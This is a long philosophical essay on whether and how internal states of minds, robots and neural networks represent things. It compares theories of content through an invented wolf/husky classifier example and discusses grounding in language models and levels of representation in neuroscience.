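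The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, defends the view that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which researchers describe with equations for how quantities change over time. In a paper of 1995 he had offered the governor as a model of how such a system could do its work without representations. He gave four arguments:

1. Standard explanations of the governor don't mention representations, and mentioning them would add nothing.
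2. A correlation between arm angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation.
3. There isn't even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind. If the load suddenly drops and the flywheel goes from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms will still be near 44° for a moment, and they control the valve all the while.
4. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, and "standing for" is too simple a notion to describe this.

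Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, holds that the arm angle does represent the speed. He says representation involves a thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user of that state. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the angle of the arms and the valve. Watt needed the arms because the flywheel's speed couldn't operate the valve directly, and the arms put information about the speed into a format that the valve's linkage could use. Bechtel argues that an explanation that describes this has identified a representation, whether or not it contains the word. He requires a user because he accepts that correlation isn't enough. He also doesn't treat the lag as an objection, because a state can be late or inaccurate and still have the function of standing in for something.

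His answer to the fourth argument is also convincing. When a driver sees the speedometer rise and eases off the accelerator, the speed changes, and so does the reading. The needle still represents the speed, even though each affects the other.

But Bechtel's conditions seem to admit the firing pin too. The pin's position depends on the trigger, the cartridge responds to the pin, and a gunsmith put it there for that purpose. If this isn't enough to make the pin a representation, the arm angle must meet some further condition to count as one. One possible difference is that the pin either strikes or doesn't, whereas the arms take a range of positions in the same order as the speeds, and the valve responds to that order. This makes the arms a little more like a map, but they still can't work offline, and nothing in the governor detects an error if they stick.

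Tonneau thinks the two sides probably had different conceptions of representation. They agree about how the governor works, and both could accept that the arm angle carries information that the valve uses, but they disagree about whether that is enough to make it a representation. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that intuitions about the governor have influenced this debate too much, and suggests the MONIAC as a better model for thinking about cognition. The economist Bill Phillips built this machine in 1949. Water flowed through its tanks and pipes as money flows through a national economy, so an economist could open a valve to see what a tax cut might do before any government tried it. This makes the MONIAC a much clearer case of structural representation than the governor.

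### A chess program and its queen

Ramsey's other rejected candidate is tacit representation, in which a system acts in accordance with information that no separate state in it carries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard example in the 1970s. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival's program by saying it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. The program had many explicit representations, but nothing in it meant "get the queen out early".

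Dennett doesn't explain how the habit arose, but it could have come from the way the program scored positions. Suppose the program gives higher scores to positions where its pieces have more available moves. The queen has no moves at the start of a game and 27 from the middle of an empty board, so the program will tend to bring it out. A programmer could produce similar play by storing a rule that rewards early queen moves. Deleting that rule wouldn't affect the other pieces, whereas if the program stopped scoring available moves, it would play all of its pieces differently.

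Ramsey objects that saying a system has tacit representations only redescribes what it is disposed to do. In his examples, as Tonneau reports them, the same standard would imply that a photocopier knows how to collate papers and that a vase represents the fact that it will break if hit hard enough. Ramsey's objection is a sound reason not to call the program's habit an inner representation. The designer's remark can still be true and useful, because people can describe a whole player's tendencies without claiming that some part inside represents them.

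Dennett used the program against Fodor's version of the theory that beliefs are inner sentences. Fodor replied that his theory requires explicit representations of what a system reasons about, such as positions on the board, but not of every rule it follows. Some rules can be built into a machine's circuits. We likewise can't tell from a language model's behaviour whether its knowledge is tacit, because a stored fact and a general disposition could produce the same answer.

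### When information is explicit

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit when a process can use it immediately, without a long search or calculation. The contrast between a stored rule and a habit may suggest that information is explicit when someone can see it written down, but Kirsh considered this a mistake.

The expressions 1,311 and 3 × 19 × 23, for example, stand for the same number but make different information explicit. A reader can see immediately that 3 × 19 × 23 is divisible by three, but has to multiply to find out whether it is larger than 1,300. When the number is written as 1,311, its size is obvious, but checking whether it is divisible by three takes some arithmetic.

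On Kirsh's view, information can be visible without being explicit. If the blocks program had to search a million unsorted lists to find `(ON A B)`, the fact would be plain to an engineer with that list on screen, but not explicit for the program. The information in a pattern of activations could also be explicit for the next layer even if the pattern looks meaningless to people. A unit in that layer computes a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so it could extract in one step whatever the probe extracts.

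Explicitness comes in degrees, because "immediately" depends on what a process can do and how much time it has. Kirsh's account also doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge, since the position of the firing pin is immediately available to the cartridge. It is better at explaining what is missing from Dennett's chess program, which has no process that can take the information that the queen comes out early and use it for another purpose, such as predicting that the opponent will attack the queen.

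### Robots without central models

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks argued that explicit models of the world get in the way when researchers build simple intelligent machines, and that it is better to let the world serve as its own model. His robots had no central store of facts, and separate layers of control connected their sensors to their motors. Vera and Simon later counted these robots as symbol systems.

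The lowest layer of one early robot, Allen, moved it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer sent it in a new random direction every ten seconds or so. A third detected distant places and steered it towards them. All three layers ran at once, and the higher ones could override signals in the lower ones. Allen could wander around an occupied room without a map of it.

Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from desks. One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, without any message from the first part that a can was there.

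Stopped wheels usually meant that a can was in front of the robot, so the arm reached for it. By Bechtel's conditions, the signal that the wheels had stopped seems to represent a can within reach. Ramsey would presumably call it a receptor. If somebody held the wheels still, the arm would reach for nothing. It is natural to call this a mistake, but one can also describe it fully as a response to stopped wheels. Either way, Brooks showed that a robot can do useful work without a central model, but this doesn't show that the robot has no internal states that stand for anything.

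### Tasks about absent or abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to Brooks and van Gelder in 1994 that their examples were too easy, because the systems could respond to direct physical signals. The engine's speed acts on the governor's arms throughout, and obstacles reflect the robot's sonar. Clark and Toribio called other tasks "representation-hungry". Some of these tasks, such as planning next year's holiday, concern things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. Others concern things that are present but share no simple physical feature, such as all the valuable objects in a room. To treat a coin, a painting and a signed contract alike, a system seems to need some inner state that groups them together.

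Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's own laboratory, supports the point about absent things. It followed walls and recorded the landmarks it passed. Each landmark got its own small control unit, connected to the units for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, that landmark's unit sent a signal that spread from neighbour to neighbour, and Toto used the signal to decide which way to go. Toto had no central map, but the connections among its units matched the layout of the building, and it could use them to head for a place it couldn't sense.

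Advocates of dynamical systems have tried to explain some representation-hungry tasks too. Lee and Calder describe a 2009 experiment by Stephen and colleagues in which people saw a row of interlocking gears and had to work out which way one of them would turn. Beginners used a slow, demanding method, but with practice they found that they could count the gears, since neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. The researchers could predict this change of strategy from the pattern of people's movements, using equations with no term for representations. The result is impressive, but it concerns when people discover the shortcut and doesn't explain how someone who counts seven gears works out which way the seventh turns.

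Clark and Toribio's argument doesn't show that every response to something absent requires a representation. Winter wheat flowers only after weeks of cold, so some lasting change in the plant must carry information about the past winter. Yet the change works like a delayed receptor, and few people would say the wheat represents winter. A rat or robot that can compare two routes before taking either needs more than this, because it must have an internal state that can vary independently of its present surroundings while it chooses.

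### Objections to structural representation

Structural representation fits this last case well, but critics object that structural resemblance is too easy to find. Ten pebbles ordered by weight have the same structure as ten cities ordered by population or ten kings ordered by reign. A rat's cognitive map shares its structure with the maze the rat is in, but also with countless other things, so resemblance alone can't make the map represent that maze.

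Defenders reply that a resemblance counts only if the system uses it. In Lee and Calder's version, the rat's success has to depend on how closely the map matches the maze. If some of the map's connections change so that it fits the maze less well, the rat should make more wrong turns. Whether the map also matches a maze on another continent makes no difference to whether the rat finds food in this one. Tonneau reports a similar reply from Ramsey, who says that the map represents this maze because the rat is running through it. This reply identifies the map's target better than its content. If the rat is in a new maze but uses a map it formed in an old one, the target is the new maze, but the content, on Lee and Calder's account, is the layout of the old one. A fuller explanation of how the map got that content requires a theory of content.

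The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto accept that structural similarity can help cause success, but deny that this gives an internal state any content. Lee and Calder answer that "accurate" and "inaccurate" describe a real relation between the map, the maze and the rat's success. If critics insist on reserving the word "content" for human communication, scientists could call the rat's version "schmontent" and lose almost nothing, but the new word would help only if it still implied that the map can be wrong.

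Marco Facchin raised a harder objection in 2021, arguing that some receptors are structural representations too. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room warms up, so its successive shapes correspond to successive temperatures, and the thermostat uses that correspondence to control the heating. With extra parts, a receptor could also work offline and respond to its own errors. If receptors don't represent, meeting the four conditions isn't enough for representation.

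Lee and Calder consider several replies. One is to look for a fifth condition that receptors fail, but they admit that nobody has a good candidate. Another is that structural representation is a matter of degree, since a cognitive map preserves relations among many places and the strip preserves only an order of temperatures. Defenders could also accept that a few elaborate receptors do represent, since a single neuron that fires at a stimulus still wouldn't meet the conditions.

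The reply about degree is the most plausible, and it also fits the governor, whose arms are slightly map-like. But it makes Ramsey's line between classical theories and neural networks less sharp. A trained network could contain states anywhere between the metal strip and the cognitive map, and its type of architecture wouldn't determine where they fall.

Ramsey says that driftwood which happens to match the route to a lake becomes a map only when somebody uses it as one. Tonneau thinks this test counts against every kind of inner representation, because people use maps to stand for places and there is nobody inside the rat to do this. Lee and Calder answer critics of this kind that parts of a brain could represent in the same sense as a whole person does, just as atoms rotate in the same sense as planets. The comparison shows that this is possible, but showing that a particular state is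 a representation requires finding a process that uses its structure to work something out.

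## What settles what a state represents

Two researchers can agree on everything that makes a unit in a network fire and everything its firing changes, yet disagree about what the unit represents. Theories of content try to identify the facts that would settle the disagreement. Most are naturalistic, meaning they explain content by relations, such as cause and effect, that don't already involve meaning. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that a good theory has to give states definite contents and allow for misrepresentation. These requirements are linked because a firing can be wrong only if there is something definite it should have responded to.

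An invented example makes the theories easier to compare. An image classifier sorts photographs of animals by species. A researcher tests one of its units on 100 photographs of wolves and 100 of huskies, all taken on snow. The unit fires for 95 of the wolves and 40 of the huskies, and whenever it fires, it raises the classifier's score for "wolf". The 40 responses to huskies are errors if the unit represents wolves, but they may all be correct if it represents animals that look like wolves.

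### Information and the disjunction problem

Dretske began with the idea that a state represents what it carries information about. On his definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report it, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. In the test photographs, the probability of a wolf when the unit fires is

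$$P(\text{wolf} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{95}{95 + 40} \approx 0.70.$$

The unit therefore doesn't carry the information that there is a wolf. If nothing else sets it off, it carries the information that there is a wolf or a husky. If that is what the unit represents, then firing in response to a husky isn't an error. One can add anything else that sets the unit off to its content with another "or", so the unit can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

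Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of what it represents. The unit's firing raises the probability of a wolf from 50% to 70%, so by this definition it carries information about wolves. But it would still do so if huskies were nine times as common as wolves, even though a firing would then raise the probability of a wolf only from 10% to 21%, and a husky would be nearly four times as likely. The firing also raises the probability of anything else that tends to occur with wolves, so the weaker definition gives the unit too many contents.

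Dretske's remedy was a learning period in which only the right things cause the state. If the training photographs included no huskies, and by the end of training only wolves made the unit fire, then the unit represents wolves and its later responses to huskies are errors. But this makes the content depend on huskies happening to be absent from the training set. A husky would have made the unit fire during training too, and it is hard to see why leaving huskies out should make the unit about wolves.

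Fodor suggested a different test. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause that thought, and zebras would still cause it if painted mules didn't. Suppose further training could stop the unit from firing at huskies without affecting its response to wolves, but anything that stopped it from firing at wolves also stopped it from firing at huskies. That would be evidence that the unit represents wolves. But the unit may respond to an outline that both animals share, and then neither response depends on the other.

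Another difficulty, Egan notes, is that a state carries information about every link in the chain of causes leading to it. A wolf affects the unit through light, a camera and a grid of pixel values. If the unit represents a pattern of pixels, a husky photograph containing that pattern activates it correctly.

### Biological and training functions

Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan first developed in 1984, base content on what a state is supposed to do. A heart's function comes from its history, so the heart keeps that function even when it stops beating. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating wolves even when a husky triggers it.

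Theorists disagree about how to identify a state's function. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it helped earlier toads catch flies. On Neander's view, the state represents anything small, dark and moving. Millikan looked instead at what the user of the state needs, which for a hungry toad is food. If a lead pellet rolls past and triggers the state, the state is correct on Neander's view and wrong on Millikan's.

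Millikan's and Neander's approaches differ in the same way about the classifier. Later layers use the unit's firing to produce the label "wolf", which is right only if there is a wolf. Millikan's approach therefore gives the unit the content wolf and counts firing at a husky as an error. On Neander's approach, the content depends on what training shaped the unit to respond to. If that is a grey animal with pointed ears, firing at a husky that looks like this is correct.

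Both answers assume that training can give a unit a function. The usual rule for adjusting a weight $w$ during training is gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Natural selection works on random variation among many animals that reproduce, whereas gradient descent calculates how to improve a single network. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the lack of randomness doesn't matter, because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. The lack of reproduction is a problem only if functions require it, and Shea counts learning with feedback among the sources of functions, alongside natural selection. The unit has its present weights partly because firing at wolves reduced the error, which is the kind of history a teleological theory needs.

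It is less clear which function that history supports. The error depends on how people labelled the photographs. If they had labelled every large grey dog on snow a wolf, training would have rewarded the unit for firing at huskies, and its function might be to indicate whatever they called wolves. One could reply that they meant to label wolves and made mistakes, but this appeals to what people meant, and a naturalistic theory of content was supposed to explain meaning without assuming it.

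### Structural match

Cummins explains representation by structural match in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his 1989 book. An adding machine turns button presses into displays, and neither is a number. It adds because there is an interpretation $I$, assigning numbers to presses and displays, under which the display always stands for the right sum. If $g$ is the machine's function from presses to displays, then

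$$I(g(x, y)) = I(x) + I(y).$$

According to Cummins, the presses and displays need nothing more to represent numbers in the machine. Even if the buttons were mislabeled, a user could work out which number each one stood for by finding the interpretation that makes the equation true.

A unit that either fires or stays silent has very little structure to match. If firing means "wolf" and silence means "no wolf", the unit is correct on 155 of the 200 photographs (95 wolves and 60 huskies). But suppose it fires for exactly the animals with upright ears. If firing means "upright ears", it is correct on all 200. A whole layer of activations has more structure, so it has fewer good matches, but rarely only one.

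Cummins accepts this consequence. He says a model represents something relative to a target and to some degree, and that asking which of two systems it "really" represents is a misunderstanding. So if the unit fires for a husky, that is an error if the target is the species, but not if the target is the ears. Someone who wants a single content for the unit has to add something to the match, such as the unit's causes, history or use.

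Errors can also be hard to locate on this account. If a program plays bridge badly, its programmer may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the data structure for an opponent's hand or in the procedures that use it. Similarly, when the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the fault may be in the unit or in later layers that give its firing too much weight.

### Shea's combination of relation and task success

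In Shea's theory, a state's content comes from the relation to the world that best explains the system's success. The theory begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system achieves reliably in varying conditions and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. In a discussion of Shea's book, Egan gives two conditions for a state involved in such a task to be a representation. The state must correlate with or structurally correspond to features of the surroundings that matter to the task, and the system must process it by an algorithm that is crucial to performing the task.

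The classifier's task is to label animals correctly. The unit's correlation with wolves helps explain how the classifier gets wolves right, whereas its response to huskies seems to explain only failures. This supports reading the unit as representing wolves, which would make it an error for the unit to fire at a husky. But the answer depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a second unit detects the facial markings of huskies and lowers the score for "wolf". The classifier then succeeds because the first unit finds animals that look like wolves and the second rules out huskies. The first unit's content would be closer to "wolf-like animal", and it would usually be correct to fire at a husky.

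This theory uses more of the available evidence than the others, but it shares a problem with the teleological theories. If a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of the classifier, the copy would label photographs just as well, but it would have no history of learning, so under this theory its unit would represent nothing. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with a "swamp creature", an exact double of a person that forms by chance. A defender can reply that content explains past success, which the copy doesn't have yet, and that the copy could acquire content once feedback began to maintain or adjust its weights. Many people will still find it odd that two identical networks could differ in whether their units represent anything.

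### Egan's intentional gloss

Egan agrees that vehicles are real and that their contents depend partly on how they relate to the world, but she denies that any naturalistic relation is enough to determine content. On her account, a computational theory of a system describes the mathematical function it computes, the processes that compute it, and the normal correlations between its states and its surroundings. That description already explains the system's successes and failures. She calls talk of content an "intentional gloss" that connects the computation to the ability the theorist wants to explain, such as seeing where things are.

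In her example, a biologist explaining how a frog survives in its pond may say that an inner state represents a fly, while a scientist explaining how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Similarly, someone who uses the classifier to count wolves could say the unit represents wolves and call it an error when the unit fires for a husky. An engineer studying what the classifier responds to could say the unit represents a wolf-like shape and call the same firing correct.

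Egan argues that the content a researcher assigns to a state has to fit the facts. Nobody could justify reading a system's states as share prices unless they followed the market, and the theorist must also show how the system uses the states. She adds that a gloss can guide research, as when a scientist calls an unknown structure an edge detector before working out how it detects edges. These points show that content isn't arbitrary, but whether the unit is right or wrong still depends on somebody's interests. Anyone who hoped to learn what the classifier itself represents a husky as will think Egan has abandoned the question.

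| Theory | Content of the unit | Is a husky firing an error? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske), requiring certainty | Wolf or husky | No | The unit can never be wrong |
| Information, with a learning period | Wolf, if only wolves set the unit off by the end of training | Yes, on that condition | Depends on which photographs someone happened to include |
| Function, by the user's needs (Millikan) | Wolf | Yes | Training rewards agreement with labels |
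| Function, by response (Neander) | Wolf-like appearance | No, if the husky has it | It is unclear which feature training selected for |
| Structural match (Cummins) | Depends on the target | Only if the target is the species | Many things match |
| Relation plus task success (Shea) | Wolf, or wolf-like animal if another unit rules out huskies | Yes in the first case, usually not in the second | An identical network without a history has no content |
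| Theorist's gloss (Egan) | Depends on what the theorist is explaining | Depends on the same thing | The unit has no standard of its own |

Testing the unit on more photographs would not remove these differences, because all the theories are compatible with the same results. A record of the training photographs, or an experiment on the unit's effects in later layers, could settle some of the conditional verdicts.

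### Conditions from several theories applied to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein avoid choosing among the theories. They collect five conditions from them and argue that language models meet every one:

- The model's activations carry information about the world.
- The activations help to cause its outputs.
- Reasoning with them resembles ordinary human reasoning.
- Relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent.
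- A process of selection produced them.

Much of their evidence for the first two conditions comes from a small model trained on the moves of Othello games. For structure, they describe experiments by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, an early model trained only on text. When Patel and Pavlick gave it examples of numerical codes for reds, it could predict the codes for blues. It could also learn to use words such as "left" and "north" for positions on a grid, even when the grid was rotated. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned from text how colours and directions relate to one another.

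An objection to the last condition is that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting text, and that the objection would also count against human representation. This is a good reply, because evolution selected people's ancestors for surviving and reproducing, and true representations were useful only as a means to that.

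They admit that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them. They also mention failures, such as when a model learns that A is B but can't say that B is A. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

The survey gives stronger support to the claim that language models have representations than to any claim about what those representations mean. The wolf unit could meet the conditions about information, causes and selection but have different contents under the theories behind those conditions. The evidence also comes from different models, so it doesn't show that any one state meets all five conditions.

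### The vector grounding problem

Language models face a version of the symbol grounding problem because a model trained only on text has had no contact with the things the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether such a model's vectors can still be about things outside language, independently of how people interpret them.

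A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrates the doubt. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer in the castaways' place. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

Researchers use "grounding" for a word's connection to sensory images, to other words, to a database of facts, or to the common understanding between two speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of these connects one representation to another and leaves open how either connects to the world. They call the missing connection referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

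Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory images are not enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. The model's words would be richly connected to sights and movements, but like a language model, it would only have learned to continue records of other people's contact with the world.

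They also deny that a structural match is enough to settle what a state represents, for the same reason as with the wolf unit. They allow that words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions, because the meanings of these words may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. But the electronic gate that fits both "and" and "or" suggests that structure doesn't fully settle the meaning even here.

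Their own solution has two conditions, both from teleological theories. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others. Text gives a language model a similarly indirect connection to the world.

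The second condition is harder to meet because predicting the next token is a task within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to later training with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well. They argue that this training gives the model the function of making true statements, so a false statement is a misrepresentation. In *Coelho Mollo and Millière*, a later blog post, they explain that inner states persist through this training because the information they carry helps the model answer correctly.

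This argument has the same weakness as the argument about labels. People can reward only what they believe to be true, and they may rank a convincing false answer above a clumsy true one. So the function could be to produce answers that people accept. The argument is stronger when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move.

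*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, and what a vector is about can matter even if the model doesn't understand language. A more serious objection, from a commenter on their blog post, is that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those in heating systems, to guide successful behaviour. If such a controller meets both conditions, then grounding is real but too common to distinguish language models from much simpler machines.

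Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts, since its training differs so much from a human life. Training may have shaped the wolf unit to respond to a mixture of outline, fur and background that English has no word for. Both "wolf" and "wolf-like animal" would then be poor translations.

### A physical criterion for misrepresentation

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve on the forum LessWrong, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. They argue that most interpretability methods look for correlations, such as a vector that is active whenever a picture contains a horse. Suppose a network's vector for horses is sometimes active for a cow at night because the network mistakes the cow for a horse. A researcher will find a vector that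 responds to both animals and may conclude that it has a mixed meaning, because correlations alone can't distinguish a mixed meaning from a mistake.

Steve adds the case of Santa Claus, who doesn't exist, so no state can correlate with him. John and Steve propose a teleological solution, in which researchers would study both what a vector does now and what training optimised it to do. John isn't sure this is the right account, but he thinks it at least addresses the problem.

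In several replies, commenters question whether training can set the standard for what counts as an error. If no cow at night ever appeared in training, nothing selected against the network's response to one. One commenter therefore proposes looking at future selection, so that the response counts as a malfunction if later training is going to remove it. This is awkward for a network whose training has ended, because whether it made an error would depend on whether somebody decided to train it again.

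Another commenter asks whether training puts pressure on individual parts at all, since a network could recognise objects perfectly by combining parts that each respond to an odd mixture of things. The arithmetic of training partly supports this doubt. With the usual measure of error, the pressure that a photograph puts on the classifier's score for "wolf" is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - y,$$

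where $s$ is the score, $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to "wolf", and $y$ is 1 for a wolf and 0 for any other animal. If the wolf unit fires at a husky and $p$ is 0.6, the pressure is 0.6, and training will weaken the unit's response or its effect on the score. If a second unit has already recognised the husky and reduced $p$ to 0.01, the pressure is only 0.01, and training leaves the first unit almost unchanged. Its husky firings do no harm in that case, and it is hard to call them malfunctions.

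Another reply is that what looks like misrepresentation may be mismeasurement. The vector a researcher extracts may only approximate the one the network uses, so a response to the wrong animal could be a fault in the researcher's method. Someone else argues that interpretability needs only an accurate account of what a network will do, not the right meanings. That is enough to predict the classifier's labels, but John and Steve also hope to read a system's goals from its inner states, and a goal has content that the world may not match.

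The most promising reply defines error by prediction. If someone who takes a cow for a horse at night confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, what they see will prove them wrong. If they expect a horse or a cow with equal confidence, their state may mean "horse or cow at night". This standard comes from the system's own expectations and needs no history of selection. It hardly applies to the wolf classifier, which predicts only a label and never checks it against further input. A language model makes many predictions, but they are about text. When it continues a flat-earther's essay with the claim that the earth is flat, it may have predicted the next words perfectly, in which case it has made no mistake by this standard.

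## The argument that representation is not one phenomenon

Theories of content disagree about the wolf unit partly because they look at different relations, such as what sets the unit off, what training selected it for and what later layers do with it. One can treat these as rival accounts of a single relation called representation. But perhaps there are several relations, and researchers use one word for all of them. The argument for this view runs as follows:

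1. The things people call representations differ in what makes them represent and in how they fail.
2. The criteria for calling an internal state a representation come apart, so one state can meet some of them and fail others.
3. If representation were a single phenomenon, all these things would share a feature that helps to explain something.
4. Every shared feature that anyone has proposed is either so weak that a person's heart rate represents their excitement, or so strong that it excludes accepted cases.
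5. So representation isn't a single phenomenon. A claim that X represents Y needs a stated sense, and evidence for the claim in one sense doesn't carry over to another.

Maps, fuel gauges and musical scores already support the first premise. The philosopher Rosa Cao adds another kind of variety in *What are representations for?* (2022), which lists at least four notions of representation and who tends to use them. In everyday speech, people mean a person's thoughts and experiences. Neuroscientists mean patterns of brain activity that vary with something the researchers are interested in. Philosophers and psychologists mean whatever has a certain role, such as carrying information for a user. In computing, the word can mean a scheme that maps contents to physical configurations, as binary notation maps numbers to strings of bits.

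A very small network is enough to support the second premise. Suppose a network has to output whether the left of two lamps is on, and someone switches each lamp independently of the other. The network's middle layer has two units. Unit $a$ is 1 when the left lamp is on and 0 when off, unit $b$ does the same for the right lamp, and the output is $y = a$.

This layer carries information about the left lamp, a linear probe could extract it, and the network uses it. The layer carries information about the right lamp in an equally convenient form, but the network ignores it. The layer also carries the information whether exactly one lamp is on, but no linear probe can extract that. The probe would compute $w_a a + w_b b + c$, and the result would have to be positive only when exactly one lamp was on. That requires $c \le 0$, $w_a + c > 0$ and $w_b + c > 0$. Adding the last two conditions gives

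$$w_a + w_b + c > -c \ge 0,$$

so the probe would also give a positive result when both lamps were on.

Whether this layer represents the right lamp depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to reuse the layer in a network that responds to both lamps has a reason to say that it does, while one who wants to explain the current network's output has a reason to say that it doesn't.

### Three levels of representation

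Baker and colleagues organise such cases around four possible features of a state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the format makes the information usable, and the system uses it. A rat in a maze, for example, could have a state that records wall texture in a usable format, even though texture doesn't help it find the food. They use these features to build three conceptions of representation, which they call levels.

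At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Heart rate therefore represents excitement. As well as leaving no room for error, this permissive sense has trouble with imagined scenes, because there may be nothing in the surroundings for the state to carry information about. It also makes processing look pointless. If a photograph $x$ determines the activations $r$ of one layer, and these alone determine the activations $s$ of a later layer, then

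$$I(x; s) \le I(x; r),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The later layer can lose information about the photograph but can't add any.

At Level 2, a representation has to be useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. This explains what intermediate layers achieve, because they can make information easier to use even while losing some of it. Researchers typically test Level 2 claims with linear probes. They also use representational similarity analysis, in which they measure how differently a system responds to each pair of pictures and check whether another system shows the same pattern of differences.

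Level 2 allows for errors. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. At Level 1, its activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct both times. At Level 2, if the region's task is to help identify people, its response to the outlet is a misrepresentation. Level 2 also covers planning. Some cells in a mouse's hippocampus normally fire at particular places, and researchers interpret some of their activity as the mouse imagining a route it has never taken through a maze. This activity may be useful later, although it doesn't match the mouse's current location.

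The weakness of Level 2 is that usefulness depends on which task the researcher has in mind. Wall texture doesn't matter for solving the maze, but it does for a rat that might climb out and look for food elsewhere. The framework gives no way to settle which description of the task is right. A state can also be useful and in a usable format without affecting anything, as with the unit for the right lamp.

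At Level 3, a state represents something only if the system actually uses it. In some experiments, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Several parts of its nervous system may carry information about the motion. When researchers intervened on one of them, area MT, the monkey's judgements changed. Baker and colleagues say that this kind of evidence explains how a system actually does something, whereas Level 2 evidence explains how it could possibly do it. Level 3 also helps to trace particular mistakes. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, an engineer can look for the internal state that made the robot act as if an object were within reach.

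Level 3 excludes some states that matter for learning. For example, someone may memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound alone. The memory doesn't help them respond to speakers until they have learned more of the language, so it doesn't count as a representation of the sentence's meaning at Level 3 until then. Level 2 is better suited to explaining how the memory contributes in the meantime.

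The fusiform face area shows why evidence for one level isn't automatically evidence for another. Baker and colleagues report that electrical stimulation of the area produces face-like experiences, and that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) reports that researchers could also use patterns of activity in the area to distinguish cats, scissors and chairs with high accuracy. The decoding results support saying that the area represents chairs at Level 2, but they don't show that people use it to recognise chairs.

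Baker and colleagues do not rank their levels, because each suits different research and the higher levels aren't simply stricter versions of the lower ones. Level 1 normally requires a state to carry information about something present. The mouse's imagined route may not do this, but it still counts as a representation at Level 2. Level 3 research can establish that a state is used without determining its format or content.

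Baker and colleagues also ran an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024. Visitors to their poster placed stickers on a grid to show the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. The answers varied, but nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels are meaningful. It also suggests that a researcher who thinks at Level 3 but has evidence only for Level 2 may write "represents" and mean more than the evidence supports. Refusing to rank the levels makes sense when choosing a research method, but a claim about use still requires evidence about use.

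Even a claim that specifies a level may be incomplete, because what a state represents can depend on what uses it. A baby's inner state of distress leads to crying. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state may represent only discomfort for the baby. In the larger system of baby and parent, it represents a need for help.

### Candidates for a shared feature

The third and fourth premises concern what all these states might have in common. Martínez says cognitive scientists postulate entities inside a system that stand for, or are about, other things. This description fits every case, but it doesn't explain what makes one thing stand for another.

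According to Poldrack, neuroscientists generally use "representation" to mean a systematic relationship between features of the world and the activity of neurons. Heart rate has such a relationship to excitement, and also to running upstairs. If we also require that the system use the state, Ramsey's firing pin may qualify, but the memorised sentence doesn't. We could exclude the firing pin by requiring that the state work offline, when the thing it represents is absent, but then the activity in MT would count only if it did more than follow the dots on the screen.

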